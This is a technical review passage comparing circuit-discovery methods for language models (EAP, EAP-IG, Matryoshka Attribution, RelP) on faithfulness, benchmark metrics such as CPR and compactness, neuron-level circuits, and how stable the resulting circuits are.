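Circuits made of edges can also fail because of gaps, since an edge out of a head carries nothing useful if the circuit has no edge into that head. Hanna and colleagues therefore build their circuits with a greedy search instead of taking the top-scoring edges, then remove every node that has no inputs or no outputs.

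### The first comparison of EAP-IG with EAP

In 2024 Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. They compared EAP-IG, which averages gradients at points between the clean and corrupted prompts, with EAP, which uses only the gradient on the clean prompt, and with exact patching of every edge. The model, edges and faithfulness formula were the same for all methods, so the differences come from the attribution method and its loss.

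| Task | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| John and Mary | Patching soon passed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 |
| "she" or "he" after a profession | Patching was ahead up to 500 edges, but both gradient methods also passed 0.8 |
| An end year later than the start year | EAP-IG was about 0.1 ahead of EAP in small circuits |
| The country of a capital city | EAP-IG was at least 0.2 ahead of EAP at every size |
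| Singular or plural verb | EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges |
| The category of a word ("diamonds, and other …") | With 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful and EAP about half |

EAP failed on verbs because its circuits had gaps. It selected many heads without any edge leading into them, and pruning removed every edge from its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, an edge that a faithful circuit needs.

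On word categories, EAP-IG's circuits also beat those from exact patching, so smaller estimation error can't fully explain its success. Hanna and colleagues caution that EAP-IG may have done so well there by missing heads that lower the metric. On every task, its scores correlated above 0.8 with the measured effects, always higher than EAP's. But when Hanna and colleagues compared the order of all edges, EAP agreed better with patching, and EAP-IG agreed better only among roughly the top 50. Agreement near the top matters more because one missing edge there can ruin the circuit, while most edges are nearly irrelevant and errors in their order hardly affect it.

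The same experiments show why faithfulness is a better measure than overlap with a known circuit. The circuits for word categories and for capitals had a node overlap of 0.58, measured as shared nodes divided by nodes in either circuit. The word-category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the word-category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference.

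### A common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller and colleagues, 2025) made such comparisons easier by fixing the tasks and metrics. Its circuit track has 12 task-model pairs. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the John and Mary task, addition and subtraction, a simple multiple-choice task, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. IPE, which scores single routes, was also tested on this benchmark.

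MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the components to all of them, and summarises the curve in two ways:

- CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
- CMD (circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

A ranking whose circuits match the full model at every size has a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0.

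As of September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the official CPR ranking for edges with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns how to order components by training gates under random budgets. Arora and colleagues report that it beat the runner-up on every pair of task and model, by 46% to 343%.

A score of 5.6 is far above the 1 that perfect agreement with the model would give. The full network always has a faithfulness of 1 and carries a quarter of the weight, so the smaller circuits must average about 7, meaning that they move the logit difference about seven times as far from its corrupted value as the full model does. Arora and colleagues trained the gates to maximise the logit difference, which CPR also rewards. On CMD the same circuits would score at least 4.6, whereas random edges score about 0.74. The result shows that training can find circuits that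 strongly favour the right answer, but it doesn't show that these circuits behave like the model. The method accepts any differentiable loss, so a loss that rewards agreement with the model might give different circuits.

### Flaws in the metric

Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at one size can make up for failures at others. Large circuits also dominate the score, because CPR measures the area on a linear scale while the ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic one. A random order gets a CPR of about 0.25 only because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 between half the network and the whole.

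Under the area formula, circuits with 20%, 50% and 100% of the components together get 85% of the weight, and those with 1% or less get 1.4%. A ranking with a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 20%, 2 at 50% and 1 at 100% would have a CPR of 1.05, slightly higher than that of a ranking that matches the model at every size.

To reward small circuits, Arora and colleagues add a metric called compactness. At each circuit size, they measure how often the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer. They average the results over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. Compactness can't exceed 1, but it doesn't account for how strongly the circuit prefers the right answer, so it doesn't measure agreement with the model either.

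The table shows averages over the 12 pairs on the validation data. "Nodes" are heads and MLP blocks, and a dash means that combination has no comparable result.

| Method | CPR, nodes | Compactness, nodes | CPR, edges | Compactness, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 | – | – |
| IG, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| Expected Gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
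| Patching a corrupted value into the clean run | 1.15 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Patching a clean value into the corrupted run | 0.28 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Matryoshka without learning | 1.33 | 0.47 | – | – |
| Matryoshka | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.59 | 0.83 |

Both IG rows use EAP-IG's rule, which violates completeness. Conductance, which preserves completeness, scored 0.83 on nodes with five steps, compared with 0.82 for EAP-IG's rule, so the choice between them barely changes the average score.

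The number of steps matters much more. Going from five to ten raised the node score from 0.82 to 1.30, and going to 30 didn't raise it further. For the John and Mary task in Qwen, the score rose from 0.25, the level of a random order, to 1.37. Hanna and colleagues' choice of five steps, which they tested on edges in GPT-2 small, is therefore too low for nodes in some newer models. Expected Gradients, which uses one random point on the line for each prompt pair, did as well as ten steps while using a tenth of the backward passes. Arora and colleagues' version uses the corrupted prompt as the baseline instead of a random example.

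Direct interventions did worse than well-tuned IG, although they measure each component's effect exactly and took at least 63,000 forward passes per task. Ranking components by restoring them one at a time in the corrupted run was about as bad as ranking them randomly. We would expect this if the tasks need many components together, and it suggests that the failure in the four-head example isn't rare.

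Matryoshka without learning should amount to a weighted form of IG on gates, and it scored about the same as IG. Learning raised CPR by more than half but compactness only from 0.47 to 0.48. On edges, EAP-IG had higher compactness than Matryoshka in 10 of the 12 pairs. When Arora and colleagues drew small budgets more often during training, Matryoshka's compactness on edges rose to 0.92, about the same as EAP-IG's, and its CPR fell only to 6.29. Matryoshka's large lead over IG therefore depends on the metric. IG with enough steps is about as good at finding small circuits that make the right answer more likely than the wrong one.

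### Circuits of neurons

Most of these tests treat an MLP block as a single component, although it contains thousands of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues looked for smaller units in Llama 3.1 8B. Their four tasks involved choosing singular or plural verbs, some with a distracting phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each task, they calculated scores from 300 prompt pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others, replacing everything outside the circuit with its mean. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. A good circuit scores close to 1 on the first test and close to 0 on the second.

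Arora and colleagues made two changes to earlier practice, one at a time. First, they built neuron circuits from the activations inside each MLP block, before the final linear map mixes them, whereas earlier circuits used the entries of the block's output vector. With IG as the attribution method in both cases, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller for the same performance. A likely reason is that the nonlinearity gives the activations natural axes, which the output vector lacks.

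They also replaced IG with RelP, an attribution method that changes the rules of the backward pass. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were then enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. This matched circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which come from a separately trained network. The choice of components had already produced most of the reduction in size, and RelP closed the remaining gap.

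They also tested a circuit by intervening on it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as Dallas. For Dallas, they picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from the 257 with high scores and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Intervening on a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that the scores led to neurons with specific effects, though the researchers chose the groups by hand and picked the multiplier for each.

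RelP's success with neurons doesn't carry over to every test. On edges between heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, its average CMD was 0.08, against 0.10 for EAP-IG and 0.08 for plain EAP. RelP and EAP tie on these averages, though Arora and colleagues conclude that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB. In the *Matryoshka Attribution* tests on nodes, RelP had a CPR of only 0.72, little more than half that of IG with ten steps. These tests differ in both components and metric, so it's unclear which accounts for the change in ranking.

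*Matryoshka Attribution* also reports results for neurons in Llama, on the same four verb tasks and four arithmetic tasks. Matryoshka's average CPR was 6.2, compared with 1.5 for IG. IG scored higher on compactness, at 0.60 to Matryoshka's 0.56, but Matryoshka reached 0.62 when the researchers drew small budgets more often.

### How much circuits vary

A faithful circuit might still depend on the particular prompts or settings used to find it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested EAP-IG and related methods for this on the John and Mary, verb and year tasks, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They compared each pair of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits. They also measured how often a circuit's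 answer differed from the full model's.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data. The three rows may not be fully comparable, because the team didn't paraphrase the verb prompts.

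Part of the variation comes from the model rather than the estimates. When Méloux and colleagues patched each edge of GPT-2 small exactly, the effect of a typical edge varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. They conclude that the scores are too noisy to identify stable circuits reliably. But averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 independent prompts leaves a standard error of about 3% of the mean. The cutoff is a more likely source of trouble, because if many edges have scores close to it, small errors determine which ones enter the circuit. Méloux and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

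The settings mattered even more than the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the researchers compared seven combinations of attribution method, way of averaging over prompts, and replacement value. On the John and Mary task, the circuit from one combination shared only one edge with the median circuit, out of 14 distinct edges across the two.

However, these circuits were poor. They had between 3 and 12 edges, and their answers differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of prompts, so the variation among them doesn't show that faithful circuits would vary as much. The year task gives better evidence. Most of its circuits gave a different answer from the model on only about 20% of prompts, yet the Jaccard index with the median circuit still fell as low as 0.09.

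Méloux and colleagues also created corrupted runs by adding random noise to the embeddings, and found that the circuits changed with the strength of the noise. This is expected, because the noise changes the baseline. They recommend reporting how much a circuit varies over at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 for a stable circuit. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges.

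### Whole blocks or single neurons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether circuits stay the same across prompts of one task and differ between tasks. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, John and Mary, and science questions. For each task:

1. They took the top 10% of components on each of 1,000 prompts.
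2. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts.
3. They set this circuit to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on 200 other prompts.
4. They repeated step 3 with the circuits of the other five tasks.

They did this once with heads and MLP blocks and once with neurons, so the comparison mainly tests the choice of components. "Reuse" in the table is the median share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. The last column shows how many percentage points further accuracy fell with the task's own circuit than with another task's.

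| Components | Method | Reuse | Extra drop from own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks barely changed from prompt to prompt, but ablating one task's circuit also harmed other tasks. Ablating the addition circuit, for example, damaged other tasks almost as much as ablating their own circuits did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the token that starts every text. Zeroing a whole MLP block removes thousands of neurons with many different functions, so the harm to unrelated tasks is unsurprising.

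Neuron circuits had the opposite strengths. Few neurons recurred across prompts, but removing the recurring ones mostly damaged the task they were found on. John and Mary was an exception. Zeroing its neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy, perhaps because the model relies mostly on attention heads for this task. In a further test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as task-specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

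The attribution method also made a large difference. For the same task and model, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. Two randomly chosen tenths of a network would have an index of about 0.05, so the methods agree more than expected by chance. But the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so a circuit's contents depended more on the method than on the task. Li and Subramani's ablations show that most of these circuits matter for their tasks, so they are useful for finding important components. They are much weaker evidence that a particular set of components is the mechanism for one behaviour.

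### How the comparison can create agreement

Different ways of comparing the same two circuits can lead to different conclusions. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs in the proof language Lean. Some problems needed one rule, such as proving "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q*, while others combined rules, such as proving "(*p* and *q*) or *r*". They extracted circuits with learned masks instead of IG, so their results are evidence about the choice of components and the comparison method, not about gradient scores.

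Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one in which training had kept 75% of the weights at zero. The two models' ten top-ranked attention heads overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties the same way in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. For example, if 50 heads in each model had the same score and the rule picked the ten with the lowest numbers, two unrelated models would seem to share all ten. Groups of connections overlapped little in any case, sometimes hardly more than randomly chosen groups would.

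Other conclusions held up better. Sheng and Fu ranked models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints by the size of their circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction. They also ablated the components that were in the circuits for combined rules but not in those for the corresponding single rules. In the sparse model, this lowered accuracy on combined problems but left accuracy on single-rule problems mostly intact. This result comes from an intervention on the model, so unlike the overlap between heads, it doesn't depend on how one counts shared components.
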